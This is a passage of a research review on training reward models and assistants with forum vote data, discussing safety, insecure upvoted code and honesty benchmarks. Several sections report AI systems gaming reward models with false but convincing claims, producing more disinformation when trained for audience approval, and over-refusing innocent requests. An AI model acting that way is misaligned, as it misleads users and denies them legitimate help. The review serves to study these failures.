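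The same team also tested SteamSHP on older collections, including Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, where the larger model scored 38.4% and the smaller one 37.9%. Both scores are a few points above Meta's figure but well below chance, so two teams independently found the reversed preference.

Lambert and colleagues also tested the models on the 221 comparisons that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities. SteamSHP-XL got 63.8% right and SteamSHP-Large 55.7%, while the best of Anthropic's 2022 reward models had reached 86%. The published figures combine all the qualities, so they don't show how SteamSHP did on honesty or harmlessness separately.

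### How much of this comes from votes

The helpfulness comparisons by paid workers in SteamSHP's training data may be enough to explain its results. Other models on RewardBench help show whether a reward model can behave this way without being trained on votes. The first column below combines the four subsets that call for refusal, again weighted by size.

| Reward model | Scored the refusal higher when it should | Scored the answer higher when it should |
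|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 12.2% | 88.0% |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-reward | 16.5% | 78.8% |
| PairRM-hf | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| UltraRM-13b | 42.2% | 94.4% |
| Open Assistant (DeBERTa) | 72.2% | 83.2% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2% | 87.2% |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-cost | 93.1% | 35.2% |

The two beaver models, neither of which was trained on forum votes, make the most useful comparison. Researchers at Peking University collected separate judgements of which reply was more helpful and which was more harmful, then trained the "reward" model on the first kind and the "cost" model on the second. The reward model has almost the same profile as SteamSHP, while the cost model favours refusals too often. So a reward model can come to prefer dangerous answers without being trained on votes. Apparently, training on any data that measures only helpfulness can have this effect.

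UltraRM-13b and PairRM-hf come closer to a second test of training on votes. Both were trained on SHP, but also on Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's summaries, so their results don't isolate the effect of the votes either. Both did better than SteamSHP on requests that call for refusal, but still got fewer than half right. Lambert and colleagues describe UltraRM as an example of a model focused on helpfulness "without a strong notion of safety".

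This pattern still appears in newer reward models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) lists fourteen baseline results on safety tests, several of them drawn from the same collections. In five, the reward model scored 0% to 27% on the subsets that call for refusal and 87% to 97% on those that call for an answer. In four others, the reward model made the opposite error and got less than 20% of the innocent requests right. These results show how common the two extremes are, but they are not evidence about votes in particular.

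SteamSHP's size is another possible explanation, though it seems a weak one. A small model might be unable to combine "answer most requests" with "refuse dangerous ones", but Open Assistant's DeBERTa model is smaller than either SteamSHP model and got 72.2% of the refusal pairs right. A small model can evidently learn to prefer refusals if its training data rewards them. Roughly quadrupling SteamSHP's size raised its score on the refusal pairs by only one point. Tests of SteamSHP can't show whether a much larger model would learn the same preference from votes alone.

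There is also no result for FLAN-T5, the model that was trained on preferences to make SteamSHP. FLAN-T5 had already learned to follow instructions, and may have favoured replies that follow them. Without its result, we can't tell how much of the preference for answering came from Reddit, how much came from Anthropic's workers, and how much FLAN-T5 already had.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page, part of a database of AI measurements, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A saturated benchmark can't rank the best reward models, but it can still identify one that scores dangerous answers above safe ones, so the saturation matters little for SteamSHP.

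### Vote pairs in Llama 2's own reward models

Meta's researchers trained their own reward models partly on votes, even though they had seen SteamSHP-XL's results. At first they used public preference data while their annotators produced better data. Their final collection had more than 1.4 million of their own comparisons and about 1.5 million public ones, including 1,038,480 from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP. Votes therefore supplied about three quarters of the public pairs and 38% of the whole collection.

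They kept the public data because they saw no "negative transfer" from it, meaning it didn't make their reward models worse. They thought it might help the models generalise and make it harder for the assistant to find replies that score well without being good. This finding covers all the public datasets together, mixed with a great deal of purpose-made data. It doesn't conflict with SteamSHP's failure, because SteamSHP had no safety comparisons to counteract what it learned from its other data.

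Both of Meta's reward models could draw on votes, but in very different amounts:

- **The helpfulness model** used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets.
- **The safety model** used all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Only 10% of its mixture was helpfulness data, from Meta and public sources.

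Touvron and colleagues don't give the share of vote pairs in either mixture, but their description is enough to estimate rough upper limits. If they sampled the public datasets in proportion to their size, vote pairs made up at most about 37% of the helpfulness mixture and 8% of the safety mixture. The true shares were lower because both mixtures also included Meta's own comparisons.

The 10% of helpfulness data improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both replies were safe, where the better reply is presumably the one with higher ordinary quality. In this way, votes may help a safety model choose between two acceptable replies without teaching it which replies are acceptable.

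Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals conflict. Touvron and colleagues suspected that this conflict confuses a single reward model during training, and expected two specialised models to have an easier task.

Specialisation improved accuracy on safety modestly. On Meta's safety pairs, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider where annotators had called one reply "significantly better". The safety model scored 94.3% on those pairs and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the helpfulness model made nearly twice as many errors. Specialisation mattered more for helpfulness, where the helpfulness model scored 80.7% on the clearest pairs and the safety model 64.6%.

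The helpfulness model's 71.0% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs is the most encouraging result here for using votes. This model could take far more of its training data from votes than the safety model could, and it scored more than twice as high as SteamSHP-XL. Its training data also included safety comparisons, and it started from a much stronger language model, so the votes probably contributed little to its score, but they didn't prevent it from learning to prefer the less harmful reply.

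## Honesty: whether upvoted answers are true, and how assistants trained on votes score

Forum votes are better suited to teaching honesty than harmlessness, but only if voters actually prefer true answers to false ones.

### Insecure code with high scores

Computer security is a good subject for checking whether upvoted answers are true, because researchers can often tell from the code alone whether an answer is sound. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined Java answers on Stack Overflow about encryption, secure connections and similar topics. They labelled an answer insecure if its code contained a known mistake, such as a fixed encryption key. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

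The insecure answers had an average score of 14, and the secure ones only 5. But a test that compares ranks rather than averages found no difference (p = 0.97), so a few very popular answers probably account for the gap. The researchers measured effect sizes with Cliff's delta, which takes one random answer of each kind:

delta = P(insecure answer scores higher) − P(secure answer scores higher)

They gave no delta for the overall scores, but with samples this large, a delta of more than about 0.06 in either direction would normally have been significant. Security therefore made almost no difference to which of two random answers scored higher.

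Answers about random-number generation were an exception. The insecure ones averaged 21 points and the secure ones 1. The delta was 0.58, which means that, ignoring ties, an insecure answer would outscore a secure one in 79% of random pairings. But the researchers tested five categories, and this one had only about thirty answers, so the result (p = 0.04) could be luck.

Acceptance by the asker was no better than votes at indicating whether an answer was secure. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so in this sample the extra point that the 2021 scoring rule gives an accepted answer barely favors secure answers.

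The study may understate how well votes separate good answers from bad ones to the same question, because it compared answers to different questions, and a widely read question attracts votes to all its answers, good or bad. The researchers also sampled only code that appeared in more than one place on the site.

Their most common type of mistake suggests why voters don't penalise bad security. A Java program may fail to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate. The quick fix is to accept every certificate, which removes both the error message and the protection. Of 505 answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure. Fischer and colleagues think people upvoted this kind of code because it is simple and solves the immediate problem. A voter can easily see that the program now connects, but not that an attacker could intercept the connection.

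The share of answers with insecure code also depends on when the data was collected. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier security studies on newer copies of the site. In the 2018 data, 9.8% of 7,444 accepted Python answers contained an insecure snippet, compared with 2.2% of 10,139 in the 2022 data. They also reran an automatic detector on C, C++ and Android code, which flagged 7.72% of accepted answers and 6.61% of the others. But only 11% of the flagged posts they checked by hand were insecure, so these rates are almost no help in judging whether accepted answers are insecure more often than others.

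Research on health advice on Reddit describes what people post but doesn't compare votes with accuracy. *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* reports that much of the lay advice in r/Dermatology promotes unproven homeopathic treatments, and warns that users may tell someone with a suspicious mole that it doesn't need a doctor's attention. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* found no obvious misinformation in the Reddit threads it covered, where commenters generally understood the limits of their knowledge. Neither study shows whether readers vote down bad remedies, which would keep those remedies from harming the training data.

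### How a false answer wins

Upvoted answers are not always true, partly because early answers get more attention. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, asked paid workers to pick the most correct of several answers to questions about English. Some workers saw the answers sorted by a score that supposedly counted earlier choices but was actually random. When there were eight answers, these workers picked one from the top half of the list 68% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had judged only by quality.

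The same researchers used a change on Stack Overflow as a natural experiment. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. The researchers estimated from 200,000 votes before the change and 2.8 million after it that a slightly higher position can raise an answer's chance of getting a vote by up to 30%.

Early answers aren't necessarily bad ones. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) cites earlier research in which the first answers on Stack Overflow tended to come from users with higher reputations. So the Stanford team's rule of keeping only pairs in which the later comment won removes a bias, but it probably also discards some good answers from experts who replied quickly.

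Readers who can't check an answer may also go by how confident or thorough it looks. The evidence for this is indirect and doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone. *The Myopia of Crowds* cites another study in which length was one of the two best predictors of which answer people would judge best, on both technical and non-technical sites. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked Reddit users who voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they hadn't opened the post or its comments first. People often judge posts by the headline, so careless voting may be less common on answers.

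Votes can also reflect agreement rather than truth. Members of the forum r/unpopularopinion are supposed to upvote unpopular opinions, but *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) quotes a member who complains that people upvote opinions they share and believe to be unpopular. The paper considers this likely, since Reddit users generally upvote what they want to see more of. This is an observation about one forum, and the effect was not measured. If it holds elsewhere, votes will be least reliable on the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, because the voters hold them too.

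Finally, some answers were right when people voted for them. An answer from 2009 keeps the points it earned before anybody knew of a flaw. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments that called an answer "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They found 52,177 such answers, and a manual check indicated that about three quarters were really obsolete. In 58.4% of cases, the comment appeared within a day of the answer, so most of these answers were probably out of date from the start. Ageing may still be more common than this suggests, since the method misses answers that became obsolete after people stopped reading them.

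### Corrections in public

The best argument for forum votes is that anybody who knows better can object to an answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an answerer recommended an obsolete programming interface, a commenter pointed this out within two minutes, and the answerer corrected the answer. A paid annotator usually works alone, comparing two replies and then moving on, so any error they miss will probably stay in the data.

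Users updated only 20.5% of the Stack Overflow answers that somebody had identified as obsolete. Of all the obsolete answers, 44.1% were accepted answers, and Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker later accepted a different one. Security flaws can last even longer. Jallow and Bugiel traced 687 Java snippets, about half from answers and the rest from questions, that researchers had labelled insecure in 2016. Users had fixed nine of them by 2023.

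A comment that corrects a flawed answer may be enough for a careful human reader, even if the answer itself is never fixed. But a reward model trained on vote pairs is given only the two answers and the label, so a correction can affect its training only by changing an answer's text or its votes. Warnings don't seem to reduce an answer's votes much. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) looked at insecure answers whose code had ended up in Android apps, and those with a security warning had significantly higher scores than those without. Voters may have appreciated the warnings, or popular answers may have had more readers who could add one.

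Developers could make better use of the comments, for example by dropping every answer that a comment calls outdated. They could find these answers with Zhang and colleagues' simple keyword search, which would be right about three times in four. Votes alone evidently contain some information about accuracy, since the Alibaba team found in 2025 that reward models trained on more votes were better at detecting planted errors.

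### Training an assistant on half a million votes

The most direct evidence on assistants comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained separate copies of one assistant, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on each of more than a dozen preference datasets. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), so the results show what an assistant learns directly from the preference pairs, without a reward model. The two datasets based on votes were SHP-2 and a collection of Stack Exchange pairs, and they used 500,000 pairs from each.

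| Training data | Source of the labels | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Factuality | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| SHP-2 | Forum votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| Stack Exchange | Forum votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 55.7 | 44.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Hired workers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
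| HelpSteer | Hired workers | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 55.2 | 45.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Website visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 55.3 | 47.8 |
| UltraFeedback (average of separate ratings) | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 55.3 | 52.8 |

The truthfulness score is the percentage of the assistant's answers to TruthfulQA that are both true and informative. The assistant answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list. The factuality score is accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The safety score combines a test for toxic text with XSTest, and the instruction-following score combines tests of how well the assistant does what users ask.

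Training on Stack Exchange votes raised the TruthfulQA score by 10.8 points, more than training on Anthropic's paid comparisons did. The benchmark has 817 questions, so the standard error of a score in this range is about 1.7 points, and chance can't plausibly explain the gain.

Factuality hardly changed with any of the datasets. The assistant trained on Stack Exchange apparently learned few new facts, so it probably became less likely to repeat a popular falsehood when a question prompted one, which would still be an improvement in honesty.

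The gain disappeared with less data. In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and trained with both DPO and PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Hugging Face had used. With Stack Exchange, truthfulness was 56.2 after DPO and 54.2 after PPO, no better than the starting assistant's 56.6. With Anthropic's comparisons it was 60.0 and 58.0, and with UltraFeedback 69.3 and 71.5. Votes might signal truth so weakly that an assistant needs hundreds of thousands of pairs to learn from them. Or much of the gain might come from long training on almost any pairs, though the same number of pairs from SHP-2 produced only half the gain. Training on the same Stack Exchange pairs with shuffled labels would help distinguish between these explanations.

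UltraFeedback needed far fewer pairs, and its labels are more specific. According to *Helpful or Safe?*, the original labels rate each reply separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A vote combines all of these with any other reason the reader had for voting.

The coding results are evidence against the idea that votes teach an assistant which answers work. Training on 500,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, which is best known for programming, lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6, and training on the same number from SHP-2 lowered it to 40.3. The training method was partly responsible. With the smaller set of Stack Exchange pairs, DPO lowered the score to 42.4, while PPO raised it slightly, to 46.4.

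Neither vote dataset changed safety much, which is surprising given SteamSHP's strong preference for answering dangerous requests. Tülu 2 had already learned to refuse before this training, and forum votes contain few dangerous requests that could undo that. Votes from Chatbot Arena lowered safety far more, from 91.8 to 58.1. Visitors to that website put their own questions to two anonymous assistants and vote for the better reply. Some ask for dangerous things and presumably vote for the assistant that complies, so these votes can directly teach an assistant not to refuse.

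### When approval is the only goal

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model trains on an audience's approval of its own writing. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between competing versions. The simplest method then trained the model on whichever version most of them preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages against the source material before and after training:

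| Misleading content | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred versions | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
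| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Misleading content increased in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. If the percentages refer to the 1,024 test articles, about 17 posts contained disinformation before training and 49 after training with the second method. One of the paper's examples inflates the number of deaths in a news story. But some other increases are tiny. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to at most 15, which could easily be chance.

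Llama's social media posts became more accurate, even though the simulated audience preferred them to the old ones. Seeking approval evidently doesn't always lead a model to make things up, and two models can respond to the same audience in opposite ways. The paper's abstract obscures some of this variation by pairing Llama's gain in vote share with Qwen's increase in disinformation when it reports the election results.

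El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's product descriptions before and after training with the second method. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the simulated audience's preferences partly matched those of real people. Participants said which description made them more likely to buy the product, so the comparison didn't test whether real buyers would notice a false claim.

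The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the news article, so it couldn't catch a false death toll. Some forum voters can check what they vote on. A Stack Exchange user, for example, can run the code in an answer and vote it down if it crashes. But a Reddit user reading a stranger's medical advice is in much the same position as the simulated audience.

Training on existing vote pairs also differs from what El and Zou did, because people wrote those answers before the assistant existed. The assistant can learn to imitate popular answers, but voters don't react to anything it invents. That changes when a developer trains an assistant against a vote-trained reward model, as Hugging Face did with StackLLaMA. The reward model then scores the assistant's own answers in place of voters, and it can't try the advice. Any false claim that makes an answer look more useful can raise the score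 unless the reward model detects that it is false.

### What the assistant knows about itself

On the tests that Ivison and colleagues used, an assistant can score lower for being honest about what it doesn't know. In their version of TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" would count as true but not informative, so it would score zero. Suppose an assistant knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it admits ignorance on the rest, it scores 60%. If it guesses and gets 10 right, it scores 70%, but also gives the user 30 false answers without warning. MMLU has the same problem, since it counts only correct choices.

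A better test would compare the assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy, both before and after training on votes. It would also include questions the assistant can't answer, such as what the user had for breakfast.

Votes may not help much on such a test. People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't post one, so examples of admitted ignorance are scarce, and those that exist reflect what the writer knew rather than what the assistant knows. Suppose one forum user looks up the exact population of a small village and posts it, and another says it's probably a few hundred. Voters will reasonably prefer the exact figure. An assistant that has never seen the figure should prefer the vague answer, but the votes label the exact one as better regardless of what the assistant knows. Training on many pairs like this could teach a model to make up exact figures when it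 doesn't know them.

Claims of experience cause a similar problem. "I've used this for years and never had trouble" is useful evidence when a person writes it truthfully, and it probably earns votes. But it is false when an assistant writes it, even if the advice is good.

Paid annotators can't see what a model knows any more than forum voters can, so their comparisons don't automatically make an assistant honest. But a developer can have them compare replies from the assistant in training, include questions it is known to get wrong, and tell them to prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident error. Forum users voted on other people's answers for their own reasons, and a developer can't change those reasons afterwards.

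## 2025: fifteen million Stack Exchange pairs and the safety results

In May 2025, Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, in a project called WorldPM (World Preference Modeling). Before any fine-tuning on human comparisons, the two larger models got more than 90% of RewardBench's safety pairs right, compared with about 37% for SteamSHP. So training on votes doesn't always produce a reward model that favours dangerous answers. But after fine-tuning on human comparisons, the models first trained on votes were clearly better at judging mathematics and code than those that weren't, and hardly any better on safety.

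### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora

The researchers first compared forums. They collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora (a general question-and-answer site). They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba language model, on each set, and another copy on Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. For comparison, they also tested ArmoRM, an existing open reward model.

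| Training data | Choices by Chatbot Arena visitors | Questions with a checkable answer | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Its mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM, for comparison | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

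Stack Exchange did best of the three forums on every benchmark, so the researchers used it for everything that followed.

The last three columns average over each benchmark's parts, including safety, and Wang and colleagues don't give the parts separately here. The RewardBench average still lets us work out a minimum safety score. If its four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) count equally, an average of 84.4 means the four scores add up to 337.6, so the Stack Exchange model scored at least 37.6% on safety even if it got perfect scores in the other three. That minimum is about SteamSHP's level.

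Perfect scores are implausible, so the true figure must be higher. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), ArmoRM scores 96.9, 76.8 and 97.3 in the three other categories. If the Stack Exchange model had matched those scores, its safety score would be about 67%. The same assumption gives about 62% for the mathematics model and 37% for the Reddit model. The models' real scores in the other categories could be quite different, so these estimates are only illustrations, but they are consistent with a large difference in safety between forums.

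The mathematics model is the most surprising. People on a mathematics site rarely ask how to hurt anybody, so if that model does reasonably well on safety, it would have to rely on what Qwen2.5 had learned before it was trained on the votes.

Wang and colleagues counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote and required only a difference in score to form a pair. The Stanford team had found that pairs with a wide margin worked better. In this study, models trained on margins of one or two votes scored 79.9% on RewardBench, and those trained on margins of 11 or more scored 85.2%. The narrow-margin models did better on RM-Bench, 75.2% to 71.1%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the margin doesn't matter, although differences of four or five points look too large to dismiss without repeated runs.

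They also tried to clean the data by dropping pairs where an existing Qwen reward model's scores contradicted the votes. This raised the RewardBench average from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange. Then they trained on the Stack Exchange pairs that such a filter would have dropped. Training on the pairs where the Qwen model's scores most strongly contradicted the votes produced a model that scored only 15.8% on RewardBench and 23.0% on RMB. Random noise would have produced scores near 50%, so the model had learned a consistent preference from these pairs, close to the reverse of what the benchmarks reward.

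Wang and colleagues kept those pairs because, they argued, the pairs reflect genuine human preferences and filtering mainly copies the other reward model's judgement into the data. Keeping them makes WorldPM a better test of votes, because with filtered pairs its safety scores might have reflected the Qwen reward model's judgement.

### What improved with more votes

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the 15 million pairs, about 30 billion tokens. Throughout training, they measured the loss on test sets unrelated to Stack Exchange. On some of these, the loss followed a power law, meaning each doubling of the training data reduced it by about the same percentage.

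Models of all three sizes improved on what the team called adversarial tests, in which the worse reply looks good but contains a planted error, leaves something out or answers a different question. Size mattered much more on objective tests, where the correct reply can be identified with software or an answer key. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six objective tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at coding and following instructions but got worse on harder tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. Only the largest model improved on all six.

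Subjective tests used the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. On these tests, training on more votes didn't help reward models of any size, and losses soon levelled off or rose.

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was partly to blame. Early in training, the reward models relied on length even more than the voters did. Accuracy was 82% almost from the start when the popular answer was the longer of the two, but when it was the shorter, accuracy began at 57% and rose slowly throughout training. The model could learn from pairs like one about whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. A short answer explaining that everything with mass has gravity got 4 upvotes, while a long and confusing one about tides, moons and Pluto got none.

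With more votes and larger models, the preference for length that Singhal and colleagues had found became weaker. Many judges on the subjective tests favour long replies, so a reward model that loses this bias can appear to get worse. But more training brought no improvement on these tests even after the researchers corrected for style, so style can't be the whole explanation.

The training loss of the largest model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. The team called this a "moment of epiphany" and took it as a sign that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. The drop happened in a single training run, and they don't connect it with a jump in score on any particular test.

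### Safety scores from votes alone

Wang and colleagues put their safety results in an appendix for lack of space. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models improved early, then levelled off above 90%. That is as good as reward models built in the usual way, five of which are listed in *ReasonGRM* (2025) with scores between 88.3% and 93.6%.

The score is also too high to come from always favouring the answer, which would get 34%, or always favouring the refusal, which would get 66%. If every pair counts equally, a model with 90% accuracy makes 74 errors in 740 pairs. Even if all 74 were on innocent requests, it would have got 70% of those requests right. By contrast, one baseline in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* favoured the refusal for 99% of XSTest's unsafe requests but favoured the answer for only 3% of its safe ones.

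On RMB's harmlessness set, as the number of votes grew, the smallest model's loss fell, the 7-billion-parameter model's levelled off, and the largest model's rose. To explain this, the researchers looked separately at RM-Bench's dangerous and innocent requests. They report that loss on the dangerous requests fell and then levelled off, while loss on the innocent ones rose late in training. They interpret this as growing caution towards requests that only seem harmful.

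In the appendix, Wang and colleagues confusingly use the name "Safety-Response" for the harmful requests. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, use it for innocent requests, which an assistant *should* respond to. If Wang and colleagues had mixed up the two sets when reading their results, the true finding would be the opposite, and the model would have become worse at preferring refusals. That is unlikely, because in a later appendix they report exceptionally high accuracy on "Safety-Refuse" and late declines on the other safety tests. So accuracy almost certainly fell on the innocent requests, and only the label is wrong.

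It is less clear why votes would make a reward model cautious. Wang and colleagues suggest that an innocent request, such as one about weapons in a game, could draw out knowledge that somebody might use for real weapons. This could justify caution, but it doesn't explain how a model would learn caution from Stack Exchange, where people have little reason to refuse questions about games.

The fading preference for long replies may be a simpler explanation. In RM-Bench's safety set, the original versions of the better replies average 385 tokens and the worse ones 438. Most of the prompts call for refusal, so refusals are probably shorter than compliant replies. A reward model that stops favouring long replies would then score better on dangerous requests and worse on innocent ones without learning anything about danger.

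Innocent requests may also explain less of the rise in loss on RMB than the researchers suppose. GPT-4 labelled both that set and the RMB helpfulness set, where more votes didn't help either, so the model may have moved away from GPT-4's preferences. A few very confident errors can also raise the loss. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a gap of 4 adds about three times as much to the total as one it ranks wrongly by 1.

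### How style control works

To test transfer through fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues took three sets of human and AI comparisons and trained two reward models on each, one starting from WorldPM and the other from the plain Qwen2.5 model. They did this at 7 and 72 billion parameters. Their main tables use style control, a correction for length and formatting. It replaces the gap between two replies' scores with

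R = α × (score gap) + β × (style gap)

The style gap covers length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. For length, the gap is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum. The researchers chose α and β to make R agree with the test labels as closely as possible, then counted a pair as correct if R favoured the better reply.

Suppose a reward model scores a 20-token refusal 0.5 below 180 tokens of burglary instructions. The length gap is (20 − 180) / 200 = −0.8. If the better reply in the test is usually the shorter one, β for length will be negative. With β = −1 and α = 1, R = −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. The pair now counts as correct, although the reward model scored the burglary instructions higher.

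Style control is reasonable for comparing two reward models, since both get the same adjustment and any remaining difference should come from content. But it can inflate the scores themselves, especially on safety tests, where refusals tend to be short, and a developer who uses the reward model gets the uncorrected version. The 72-billion-parameter model trained only on the largest set of comparisons scored the refusal higher for 88.7% of RM-Bench's dangerous requests before style control and 96.8% after it.

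### Fine-tuning on human comparisons

The three sets differ greatly in size. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons, and the researchers used only its helpfulness ratings. UltraFeedback supplied about 100,000 pairs. RLHFlow has about 800,000 according to the paper, although the file name in a footnote contains "80K". The name also ends in "wsafety", so the set presumably includes safety comparisons.

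Wang and colleagues report relative gains, so a rise from 60.75% to 69.30%, or 8.55 percentage points, appears as 14.08%. The table below instead gives the average change in percentage points when training starts with votes. The eight objective tests cover mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and following instructions. The three adversarial tests use planted errors and polished but wrong replies.

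| Parameters | Comparisons used for fine-tuning | Eight objective tests | Three adversarial tests | Four safety tests | Safety tests without style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | HelpSteer2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 72 billion | UltraFeedback | +3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 72 billion | RLHFlow | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 7 billion | HelpSteer2 | +2.6 | +4.8 | +2.1 | +4.2 |
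| 7 billion | UltraFeedback | +2.1 | +1.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 7 billion | RLHFlow | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +0.7 |

Training on votes improved results on the objective tests in all six cases. As in 2021, the improvement was smaller when there were more comparisons. The safety changes are smaller than these improvements and include both gains and losses. For the larger model, they are so close to zero that, with UltraFeedback, leaving out style control changes the sign.

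The four safety tests had these individual results, with style control. Each cell gives the accuracy without votes, then with them.

| Model and comparisons | RMB harmlessness | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench, dangerous requests | RM-Bench, innocent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, HelpSteer2 | 69.42 → 70.34 | 92.03 → 93.51 | 99.65 → 99.12 | 95.54 → 97.13 |
| 72B, UltraFeedback | 69.57 → 68.43 | 93.45 → 93.51 | 98.59 → 98.24 | 98.41 → 98.41 |
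| 72B, RLHFlow | 60.47 → 59.96 | 92.09 → 92.03 | 96.83 → 97.18 | 98.41 → 97.13 |
| 7B, HelpSteer2 | 72.73 → 73.99 | 90.68 → 94.53 | 99.65 → 99.30 | 90.45 → 93.95 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 69.74 → 70.92 | 91.76 → 89.46 | 98.94 → 98.94 | 96.50 → 96.82 |
| 7B, RLHFlow | 62.86 → 63.79 | 90.88 → 92.03 | 98.59 → 99.12 | 92.99 → 96.18 |

Three of these tests leave little room for improvement. A score of 99.65% on the dangerous requests means the model got 283 of the 284 right. On the 157 innocent requests, the larger model's gain with HelpSteer2 is two or three prompts.

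Wang and colleagues give no error bars and don't report repeating any of the runs. With RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, the standard error is about one point at this level of accuracy, so most of the changes in safety accuracy could be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 3.85 points with HelpSteer2 (28 pairs) is harder to attribute to chance. But the same model lost 2.30 points with UltraFeedback, so whether training on votes helps may depend on which comparisons the model is trained on afterwards.

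The reward models trained without votes already did well on safety. The 72-billion-parameter one scored 92% on RewardBench's safety pairs after training on only 7,000 helpfulness comparisons. Training on helpfulness comparisons doesn't reliably produce this result, since the reward models that Bai and colleagues trained only on such comparisons in 2022 scored far below chance on harmlessness. Much of the ability may have come from Qwen2.5's own training, which would have left little for the votes to add.

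RMB's harmlessness set leaves more room for improvement, with scores between 60% and 74%. Two of the conventional reward models in *ReasonGRM* scored 71.2% and 72.1% on its pairs. Training on votes raised the smaller model's accuracy by about one point with each set of comparisons. The larger model gained 0.9 points with HelpSteer2 and lost 1.1 and 0.5 with the other two sets. If votes carried much information about harm that the comparisons lacked, the scores should have risen more.

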